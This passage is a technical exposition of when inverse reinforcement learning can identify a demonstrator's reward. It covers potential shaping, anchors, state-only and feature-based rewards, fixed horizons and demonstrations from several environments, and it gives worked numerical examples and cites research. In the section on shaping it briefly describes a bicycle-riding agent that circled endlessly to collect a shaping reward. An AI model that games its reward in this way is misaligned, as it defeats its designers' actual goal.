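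Since v can be any function, it can be zero everywhere. The reward is then λ log π(a|s), which the observer can calculate without knowing the transition probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) calls it a pseudo-reward. An agent with this reward values all states equally, so it would follow the same policy in any environment with the same states and actions.

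Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. These methods treat the probability of a run as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions, which in effect makes the value function constant. Demonstrations can't disprove this assumption, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits some reward consistent with it.

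### The two-state example with an 80/20 policy

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example moves out of L 80 per cent of the time and stays in R 80 per cent of the time, and the observer knows that λ = 1. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.223 and −1.609. With a discount factor of 0.5, Theorem 1 gives

- staying in L: −1.609 + 0.5 v(L)
- moving out of L: −0.223 + v(L) − 0.5 v(R)
- staying in R: −0.223 + 0.5 v(R)
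- moving out of R: −1.609 + v(R) − 0.5 v(L)

The table shows the result for three choices of v(R), with v(L) = 0 throughout.

| State | Action | Probability | v(R) = 0 | v(R) = 1 | v(R) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| L | move | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.723 | −2.223 |
| R | stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.277 | 1.777 |
| R | move | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.609 | 2.391 |

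All three rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, so the behaviour does not determine the sign of an individual reward. Staying in R has a slightly negative reward in one column and a positive reward in the other two. The behaviour also does not determine which action in a state has the higher immediate reward. When v(R) = 4, the action that the demonstrator usually avoids has the higher immediate reward in both states. The demonstrator usually leaves L and stays in R because R is worth much more in the long run. According to Cao and colleagues, the fundamental difficulty is that Q combines the immediate reward with preferences over future states, and a single policy is not enough to separate them.

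The policy still says a lot more than that of a perfect demonstrator. With a, b, c and d again standing for the four rewards in the order of the table, perfect optimality required only that a ≤ (b + c)/2 and d ≤ (3c − b)/2. The 80/20 policy turns these inequalities into equations:

(b + c)/2 − a = 1.386

(3c − b)/2 − d = 1.386

The rewards that fit now form a two-dimensional plane instead of a four-dimensional cone. The plane excludes constant rewards, which are consistent with any perfectly optimal demonstrator. It also excludes the reward of 1 for staying in R, which makes the two left-hand sides 0.5 and 1.5.

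### Potential shaping

A noisily optimal policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping. If two rewards fit the same policy and have value functions v₁ and v₂, their difference is the shaping term w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′), where w = v₁ − v₂.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping for a different purpose: to find which extra rewards a programmer could add to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Klassen's (2016) slides on their work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe what can go wrong. Two researchers training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each lap.

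Potential shaping avoids this because an agent pays back what it gains when it returns to where it was. Along any run, the added rewards are

[v(s₀) − γ v(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γ v(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γ v(s₃)] + …

Everything cancels except v(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. All policies gain the same amount, so neither a perfectly optimal nor a noisily optimal agent has any reason to change its behaviour. (Ng and colleagues write the added reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so their potential Φ is −v.)

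Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make an agent's policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof requires the transition dynamics to be "complete", and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker conditions in 2022.

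This converse covers changes that are safe in every environment, not the full set of rewards that fit a policy in one particular environment. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, that set is much larger. For a noisily optimal demonstrator, Theorem 1 shows that shaping produces the whole set, but its shaping term is an average over the next state, calculated with the transition probabilities of the environment where the observer collected the data. The term that Ng and colleagues add depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts if the transitions change, whereas a table of rewards for state-action pairs does not.

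Suppose the two actions in the example swap effects, so that choosing "move" in L leaves the agent there. With the reward for v(R) = 0, an agent in L still chooses "move" 80 per cent of the time, but with the reward for v(R) = 1, it does so only 60 per cent of the time. The two rewards are therefore no longer equivalent, as they were in the old environment. If the observer had written the shaping as v(s) − 0.5 v(s′), using the actual next state, the agent would choose "move" 80 per cent of the time under both rewards.

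Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the demonstrations identify the difference in return between any two policies that start from the same states, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. This difference is therefore the same for every reward in the class. In the example, moving once from L and then staying in R for ever earns 2.77 more than staying in L for ever, under all three rewards in the table. The observer can therefore use the pseudo-reward to compare policies without choosing a value function. Van der Laan and colleagues apply this to cases where an option disappears, for instance from an online platform or a menu of medical treatments. The pseudo-reward correctly predicts both the decision-maker's new behaviour and the resulting change in return.

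However, the 80/20 policy doesn't show how much reward the demonstrator should give up to start in R rather than L. With the bonuses for randomness included, R is worth 0, 1 and 4 more than L in the three columns of the table.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The class is larger if the reward can also depend on the next state, S′. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 100 and −98. The demonstrator chooses before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its choice. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution. This includes any change to the reward for transitions that never occur. Their Theorem 3.3 states that a noisily optimal policy determines a reward that can depend on the next state only up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

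In the two-state example, a reward of this kind has eight numbers, because each of the four state-action pairs has two conceivable next states. The policy still fixes only two combinations of them. Four of the six free numbers belong to impossible transitions, such as staying in L and ending in R, and are harmless as long as those transitions remain impossible. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution disappears.

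The same theorem covers a second model of noise, Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also chooses by a softmax, but calculates Q as if it will act perfectly from the next step on. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity has exactly the same form, although the two models generally imply different rewards for the same data. With the true reward in the two-state example and λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator moves out of L 62 per cent of the time and stays in R 82 per cent of the time, compared with 59 and 79 per cent in the entropy model. An observer who uses the wrong model will therefore get the differences between actions slightly wrong, even with unlimited data.

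### The same result in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice explain imperfect-looking behaviour differently. In their standard model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. A commuter who usually takes the train may drive today because a friend needs a lift. The shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right.

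*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' model and the entropy model are equivalent. If the shocks have mean zero and the standard scale, and λ = 1, the same reward leads to the same Q, policy and distribution of states and actions in both models. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show whether the demonstrator's less common choices are random lapses or sensible responses to something the observer missed. This affects the meaning of the inferred reward, which in the economists' model leaves out part of what the agent gains from its choices.

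The equation that turns the ratio of two choice probabilities into a difference in Q is known in economics as the Hotz–Miller inversion. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that, for given transitions and discount factor, two payoff functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues later proved essentially the same result for the entropy model. Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every state as an anchor.

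### Infinite state spaces and pairs that are never visited

These results assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Seeing only runs is less of a problem here than with a perfect demonstrator, because a noisily optimal demonstrator tries every action and so, given enough runs, visits every state it can reach. The 80/20 demonstrator, for example, leaves R one time in five, so it soon shows what it does in L as well. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only ambiguity added by watching runs instead of knowing the policy is that the rewards for unreachable transitions can be anything.

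*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to infinite sets of states and actions, such as the positions and speeds of a robot. Each run has a fixed number of steps, so the potential can change from one step to the next and is zero after the last. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change on a set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. Which sets have probability zero depends on the environment and the starting distribution but not on the reward, because these sets are the same for all noisily optimal policies at a positive temperature.

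In a finite environment, these are just the pairs that the demonstrator cannot reach. In a continuous one, they can also include individual points. If a robot's position varies continuously, it may have zero probability of passing through one exact position at a given step, so the reward there could be a million without affecting the robot's behaviour. An observer can rule out such isolated spikes by assuming that the reward varies smoothly. This assumption helps less with a whole region that the robot cannot reach, because many smooth rewards are possible there and the demonstrations provide no evidence for choosing among them.

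## Assumptions about the reward that make it unique

A noisily optimal policy leaves one free number v(s) for each state, in the formula from the previous section:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

An assumption about the reward can make it unique, or unique up to a constant, by adding enough equations for v. Demonstrations from a second environment can do the same. Some assumptions are compatible with only a few policies, so the demonstrations can refute them. Others are compatible with every policy, so the observer has to know from another source that they are true.

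### Anchors

When economists use one action as an anchor, they often choose one that amounts to doing nothing and set its reward to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to weighted averages. The observer chooses weights μ(a|s) that add up to 1 in each state, and assumes that

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

for a known function g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual anchor. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. Substituting the formula for r gives

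v(s) = g(s) − λ Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σₐ μ(a|s) Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

This is the equation for the value of a fixed policy, where v is the value function of an agent that follows μ and receives the first two terms as its reward in each state. Because γ is less than 1, the equation always has exactly one solution. An anchor in every state therefore determines the reward completely, including the constant.

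In the two-state example, the noisily optimal demonstrator with the true reward and λ = 1 moves out of L 58.6 per cent of the time and stays in R 79.4 per cent of the time. The formula gives

- staying in L: −0.882 + 0.5 v(L)
- moving out of L: −0.534 + v(L) − 0.5 v(R)
- staying in R: −0.231 + 0.5 v(R)
- moving out of R: −1.579 + v(R) − 0.5 v(L)

Suppose the observer correctly assumes that moving earns no reward in either state. Setting the second and fourth lines to zero gives v(L) = 1.765 and v(R) = 2.462. The other two lines then give a reward of 0 for staying in L and 1 for staying in R. The table compares this anchor with two others.

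| Anchor | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving earns 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

With the second anchor, the demonstrator appears to enjoy arriving in R and hate leaving it, but get nothing from being there. All three rewards produce the same behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can show which anchor is right. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that a normalisation picks out a single reward, but that reward is the true one only if the true reward satisfies the normalisation.

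A wrong anchor does not affect comparisons between policies that start from the same states in the same environment, but it does affect other conclusions. With the bonuses for randomness included, starting in R is worth 0.70 more than starting in L under the true reward, but with the second anchor it appears worth 1.30 less. Similarly, if the demonstrator stopped caring about the future, it would split its choices evenly in L under the true reward, but under the reward from the second anchor it would move 73 per cent of the time.

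The observer also needs enough data on the anchor action, since the calculation uses the logarithm of its probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this in a simulation with 2,500 runs and between 5 and 40 actions. With more actions, the demonstrator took the anchor action about 800 times instead of 6,400. The mean squared error of DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on observations of the anchor action, rose above 4. The new method, GenPQR, learns from transitions under all the actions, and its error stayed below 0.5.

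The observer can sometimes measure the anchor. Suppose a second data set records states and average outcomes, but not actions, for people who follow the same policy as the demonstrator. The average outcome in each state is then g(s), with the demonstrator's policy as the weights. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 runs of such data cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21, even though its original anchor action was correct. The observer must still assume that the recorded outcome is what the demonstrator cares about.

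### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is the same for every action in a state, the formula must give the same answer for any two actions a and a′. This requires

λ log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a′)] v(s′)

With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) such equations in n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if these equations have a solution.

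In the two-state example, both equations depend only on v(R) − v(L), and they agree only if the demonstrator moves out of L as often as it stays in R. The demonstrator above moves out of L 58.6 per cent of the time but stays in R 79.4 per cent of the time, so the equations disagree. This is consistent with the true reward, which depends on the action. The 80/20 policy from the previous section meets the condition. It implies that v(R) − v(L) = 2 log 4 and that being in R earns 2.77 more per step than being in L.

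Even when a solution exists, it may not be unique. Suppose the expected value of some function κ at the next state may depend on the current state but not on the action. Adding κ to v then changes the reward by κ(s) minus the discounted expectation, so the new reward is still state-only and still fits. Constant functions always have this property, and Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when no other functions do.

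Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used state-only rewards to remove shaping. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learning agent, which is trained to fool it. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. They prove that, if transitions are deterministic and the true reward is state-only, the ideal g is the true reward plus a constant and the ideal h is the value function plus a constant. The proof requires the environment to be "decomposable", which roughly means that knowing the sum a(s) + b(s′) for every possible transition is enough to separate a from b.

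According to Cao and colleagues, this condition is imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. In their version, two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, by the same action or different ones. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same is true for stochastic transitions, provided that the number of linearly independent actions in each state equals the number of states that can come next.

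The proviso is needed because chance can link states without giving the demonstrator a choice. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the behaviour contains no information about the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a simpler test, that P − I should have rank n − 1, where P is the transition matrix, I the identity matrix and n the number of states. The one-action environment passes this test, so the test can't be sufficient.

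Linking can also fail in an environment that looks varied. Suppose the demonstrator can go from A to B or C, but C leads only to B, and B only to A. B and C are linked, but A is not linked to either. With a discount factor of 0.5, suppose the reward falls by 1 in A and rises by 2 in B and 1 in C. The discounted reward for the loop from A to B and back changes by −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and for the loop through C and B it changes by −1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0. The demonstrator's choice in A stays the same, so its behaviour can't reveal the change.

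### A fixed end and a reward that does not change over time

If the process ends after a known number of steps, T, behaviour near the end can separate immediate from future reward. The observer must assume that the reward function is the same at every step, and must know the terminal reward, which the demonstrator gets for the state it ends in. The demonstrator's policy now depends on how many decisions remain. With the true reward, λ = 1 and a terminal reward of zero, it behaves as follows in the two-state example:

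| Decisions left | Moves when in L | Stays when in R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 79.3% |
| No end | 58.6% | 79.4% |

At the last decision, the choice probabilities depend only on immediate rewards. The even split in L shows that staying and moving earn the same there, and the 73.1 per cent in R shows that staying earns 1 more than leaving. These probabilities do not show how the rewards in L compare with those in R. One step earlier, the probability of moving out of L is 57.7 per cent instead of 50. The immediate rewards have not changed, so R must be worth more than L when one decision remains, and 57.7 per cent corresponds to a difference of 0.62. If x is the reward of either action in L and y is the reward for leaving R, then L is worth x + log 2 and R is worth y + log(1 + e), which is y − x + 0.62 more. The difference is 0.62 only if y equals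 x, so the reward is known up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues generalise this calculation. Q minus λ log π equals the state's value for every action, so the observer can calculate the starting state's value along any sequence of actions, and all the results must agree. The unknowns are the values of the n states when one decision remains. Each sequence gives an equation in which a state's coefficient is the expected discounted number of visits to it. The environment has full action-rank if the matrix of these coefficients has rank n. In the two-state example with T = 2 and a start in L, staying gives the row (1.5, 0) and moving gives (1, 0.5). The rows are independent, so the matrix has rank 2.

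The environment also needs full access, which means that the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision. Their Theorem 3 shows that the reward can't be identified up to a constant unless the environment has full access at some horizon. Theorem 4 shows that, with full access at horizon T, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the environment has full action-rank.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments with deterministic transitions. If there is also a single starting state, the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its return, so the demonstrations determine the return of every run up to a common constant. If the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward of each pair can be recovered from these returns for a long enough horizon exactly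 when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. If the agent can reach every pair in exactly T₀ steps from some starting pair, a horizon of 2T₀ is enough.

A single action that leaves the agent in place is enough to make such an environment aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values use a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

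The three-state example becomes periodic if C leads straight back to A, because every loop then has two steps. A demonstrator that starts in A is there at every even step and in B or C at every odd step, whatever it chooses. Adding 5 to the reward in A gives every run the same bonus, so the change cannot be inferred from the behaviour, even over a longer horizon. The original example, where C leads to B, has loops of two and three steps. Cao and colleagues show that seven steps are enough to determine its reward up to a constant, although assuming a state-only reward was not enough without a fixed end.

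Corollary 1 in Kim and colleagues extends the result for deterministic transitions to any known terminal reward. It covers environments with a self-loop at the start, or two loops through the start whose lengths have no common factor, as long as the agent can reach every state. For stochastic transitions, they again require one independent action for each possible next state. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, every action leads to a random state, so the demonstrator chooses its actions at random even if one state earns 10 more than the rest.

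Most of the evidence about the free function comes from the last few decisions. In the table, the policy with three decisions left is already within 0.1 percentage points of the policy for a task with no end. A long run therefore contains little more information than a short one, and the observer needs many runs that reach the end. Assuming the wrong terminal reward also distorts the inferred reward. If the demonstrator expected a further reward of 2 for finishing in R, moving out of L at the last decision would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 more than staying. An observer who assumed a terminal reward of zero would conclude that moving itself earns 1 more.

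### Rewards built from known features

Many algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a landmark, and infer only the weights. Let F be the matrix that lists the value of each of p features for every state-action pair, so that the reward is Fω for some list of weights ω. Let M be the matrix that turns a function v of the state into its shaping term. Without a fixed end, the weights and values must satisfy

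Fω − Mv = λ log π

The solution is unique exactly when the columns of F and M together are linearly independent, so that the combined matrix has rank p + n. This requires at most n(k − 1) features.

Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is staying in R. The demonstrator's policy fixes two combinations of the four rewards, which become ω/2 = 0.5 and 3ω/2 = 1.5. Both give ω = 1. For the 80/20 policy, both right-hand sides are 1.386, so ω would have to be both 2.77 and 0.92, and no reward of this form fits. A policy can therefore rule out a feature assumption. A feature assumption can also leave a weight undetermined. For example, a feature that measures progress towards a goal as the current distance minus the discounted distance at the next step is pure shaping, so its weight can take any value.

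Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, gave a fast test for whether the reward is unique up to a constant when the problem has a fixed end. They write one linear equation for each state, action and time step, with the rewards and the values at each step as unknowns. They leave out states that the agent cannot reach at a given time, then find all solutions to the equations with the right-hand side set to zero. The reward parts of these solutions form the space of undetectable changes to the reward. If this space has dimension one, it contains only constants, and the reward is unique up to a constant. The number of equations grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the number of action sequences in Cao and colleagues' matrix grows exponentially.

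The test used a 5 × 5 grid with a horizon of 15 and a 10 per cent chance that a move goes astray. The reward was unique up to a constant on the open grid, but not when the agent could no longer stay in the same cell. It was also ambiguous when the agent started in a strip that it could leave but not re-enter, or in a walled column where it could only move upwards. In these two cases, the undetectable changes to the reward affected the cells in the strip or along the wall.

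Restricting the reward to combinations of given features can resolve such cases, because it rules out undetectable changes that the features cannot produce. Shehab and colleagues added a burger joint and a charging station to the walled grid, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to the two. This removed the ambiguity along the wall in all four layouts they tried. In three of the layouts, the reward was determined exactly, because no combination of the two distances is the same in every cell. They say the reward can be recovered exactly in the fourth as well, but by their own calculation it is determined only up to a constant. This happens, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell.

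### The least-squares reward

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, make the answer unique without assuming anything about the true reward's form. From all the rewards that fit the policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair in the long run. There is always exactly one. In the two-state example, with the demonstrator used for the anchors, it is

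| | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares reward | −0.45 | −0.26 | 0.36 | −0.83 |

The least-squares reward has a weighted average of zero, because adding a constant is a permitted change and any other average would make the weighted sum of squares larger. The weights come from the demonstrator's behaviour, so the same true reward can give different least-squares rewards at different temperatures, even if the observer knows the temperatures.

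The advantage of this choice is that it limits estimation error. If the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's long-run state frequencies are known, the least-squares reward is an orthogonal projection of λ log π, so its error, averaged over the demonstrator's visits, is no larger than the error in the estimate of λ log π. The error bound for anchored rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* is less favourable, with factors that grow as γ approaches 1 and as the anchor action becomes rarer.

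Belomestny and colleagues also work out how fast the estimate improves with the length N of the recording. If the states are points in d dimensions and Q is smooth of order β (roughly, has β derivatives), the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. For two dimensions and β = 2, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of about 4.6. They prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in a closely related problem where the shaping term is already known. They also give a second algorithm for observers who don't know the transitions. It estimates the projection from the recording, which adds error terms.

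All these guarantees concern the distance between the estimate and the least-squares reward. Belomestny and colleagues describe their method as choosing a representative of the class and do not claim that it removes the ambiguity. With more data, the estimate in the two-state example would approach the second row of the table but would not converge to the first.

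## Demonstrations from several environments, and using the reward in a new one

An observer can separate immediate reward from the value of future states by comparing behaviour under the same reward in two settings, but not from a single policy. If a demonstrator becomes more patient, for example, its immediate rewards stay the same but the future counts for more, so any change in its behaviour must come from differences in the value of future states. Changing where actions lead has a similar effect.

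### One reward under two discount factors

In the two-state example, two noisily optimal demonstrators share the true reward and λ = 1 but have different discount factors. The first, with a discount factor of 0.5, leaves L 58.6 per cent of the time and stays in R 79.4 per cent of the time. The second, with a discount factor of 0.9, leaves L 66.5 per cent of the time and stays in R 84.4 per cent of the time. The observer knows both policies and both discount factors, but not the reward.

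Each policy gives an expression for every reward in terms of that demonstrator's value function, v₁ or v₂. The reward is the same for both, so the expressions must be equal:

- staying in L: −0.882 + 0.5 v₁(L) = −1.094 + 0.1 v₂(L)
- moving out of L: −0.534 + v₁(L) − 0.5 v₁(R) = −0.408 + v₂(L) − 0.9 v₂(R)
- staying in R: −0.231 + 0.5 v₁(R) = −0.170 + 0.1 v₂(R)
- moving out of R: −1.579 + v₁(R) − 0.5 v₁(L) = −1.856 + v₂(R) − 0.9 v₂(L)

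Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which R is worth more than L to the two demonstrators. Subtracting the first line from the third, and the second from the fourth, gives

0.651 + 0.5 D₁ = 0.924 + 0.1 D₂

−1.045 + 1.5 D₁ = −1.448 + 1.9 D₂

The solution is D₁ = 0.70 and D₂ = 0.76. Staying in R therefore earns 0.651 + 0.35 = 1.00 more than staying in L. The same substitution shows that the other three rewards are equal, so the observer has found the true reward up to a constant.

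The four equations impose three independent conditions on the unknown values, which leaves one check on the assumption that the demonstrators share a reward. The log odds of moving out of L and the log odds of staying in R must rise by the same amount between the two demonstrators. Here both rise by 0.34. If they rose by different amounts, no single reward could explain both policies.

### Which pairs of environments are enough

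Cao and colleagues give a general condition. Take two decision processes with the same states and actions, discount factors γ and γ̃, and transition probabilities P and P̃. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the condition means that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments.

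Their Theorem 2 concerns two noisily optimal demonstrators who share a reward in such a pair of environments. Either no reward fits both policies, or the reward is unique up to a constant. The proof follows the same steps as the example. Theorem 1 expresses the reward through v for the first demonstrator and through ṽ for the second, and setting the two expressions equal gives

λ log [π(a|s) / π̃(a|s)] = ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

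The observer knows the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown values. If two pairs of value functions solve the equations, subtracting the equations for one pair from those for the other cancels the left-hand side. The differences w and w̃ between the pairs then satisfy the equation in the definition, so one of them is constant, and the two solutions give rewards that differ only by a constant.

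In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the equations for staying are 0.5 w(L) = 0.1 w̃(L) and 0.5 w(R) = 0.1 w̃(R), so w̃ is five times w in both states. The equation for moving from L to R becomes w(L) − 0.5 w(R) = 5 w(L) − 4.5 w(R), which is true only if w(L) = w(R). Both functions are therefore constant, so the pair of environments is value-distinguishing.

Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They fitted a reward to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, starting the optimiser from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fits consistently found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. They attribute the remaining error to the optimiser.

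*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the value-distinguishing condition that a computer can check directly. The test uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side for each action a, then stacking the results for all actions. With two demonstrators and n states, this matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the missing rank corresponds to the constant. For three demonstrators, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

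In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the required value. The rank condition also held on a 100-cell grid where the agent moved at random 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. In both cases Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant. Varying only the discount factor on the grid also worked.

If the transitions are the same for both demonstrators, two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant only if the environment meets the condition that would make a state-only reward unique from a single policy. The three-state environment from the previous section fails this condition. Its reward has four values, but the demonstrator makes a choice only in A, so two policies give only two numbers. This leaves two dimensions of the reward free, and only one of them is the constant. By contrast,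 Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors are always enough in one-dimensional control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. Each policy confines the unknown coefficients to a line, and a different discount factor changes the line's direction.

Demonstrations from several environments can all come from one person. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a demonstrator who adapts as conditions change, a situation common in economics and finance. The demonstrator's reward must stay the same throughout.

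### Variables outside the demonstrator's control

Some parts of a state, such as the weather or the stock market, change independently of anything the demonstrator does, and economists call them exogenous variables. Rolland and colleagues prove that if a state includes an exogenous variable whose next value depends only on its current value, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

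Suppose a farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake. This adds to the farmer's reward on sunny days, but the farmer can't affect how many there are, so every policy gains the same amount. The farmer will therefore behave the same way whether the enjoyment is large, small or negative.

Their example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its randomly fluctuating productivity, each with 20 possible levels, for a total of 400 states. The researchers combined two environments that differed in how volatile productivity was. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed.

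Assuming a form for the reward solved the problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, the corresponding matrix must have rank 2n + p for the reward to be fully determined. If some combination of the features is constant, the matrix must have rank 2n + p − 1 for the reward to be unique up to a constant. With three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment), the rank was 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, so the researchers could recover the weights of 1, 1 and −1.

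### Nearly identical environments

Even when the rank condition holds, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how different the environments are. In the two-state example, any two different discount factors satisfy the condition, even 0.5 and 0.51. But solving the equations involves dividing by 2(γ₂ − γ₁), so the closer the discount factors are, the more an error in the policies is magnified in the recovered reward.

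Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by the ratio of the largest singular value of the system of equations to the second-smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The ratio uses the second-smallest because the smallest is always zero, due to the constant. A large ratio means small errors in the data can produce large errors in the solution. The table shows the ratio for two values of the second discount factor, with the first fixed at 0.5. The last column shows the inferred advantage of staying in R over staying in L when the observer's estimate of how often the second demonstrator stays in R is half a percentage point too high. The true advantage is 1.

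| Second discount factor | Moves when in L | Stays when in R | Ratio | Inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66.5% | 84.4% | 7.5 | 1.01 |
| 0.51 | 58.8% | 79.5% | 251 | 1.54 |

The same small error matters about 60 times as much in the second case. The policies for 0.5 and 0.51 differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so an observer would need a very large number of observations to measure the difference reliably.

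Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading, because an arbitrarily small change to a matrix can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues show that when each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true environments satisfy the condition if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. For a system with the singular values of the two-state example, this allows an ε of up to about 0.18 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only about 0.009 with 0.5 and 0.51.

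### Choosing environments for an optimal demonstrator

A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward in each environment, but an observer who can design the environments can make up for this. Amin and Singh study this case for rewards that depend only on the state. Demonstrations cannot reveal the reward's scale or an added constant, so Amin and Singh fix both by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. They then try to identify each state's reward on that scale.

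Suppose first that the observer can make any action lead anywhere. The method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the demonstrator either stay in its current state for ever or switch to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so repeated knockout rounds quickly find the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
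2. Make the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, let the demonstrator either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it is indifferent, the reward in that state is 1 − α. The observer searches for this α by repeatedly halving the range, separately for each state but in the same environments.

The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the search. Because the observer controls the odds, a series of choices can show how much better one option is than another, even though each choice shows only which is better.

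Most observers can't change the environment so freely. For observers who must choose from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the demonstrator does. They prove that, to rule out almost the same volume, this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

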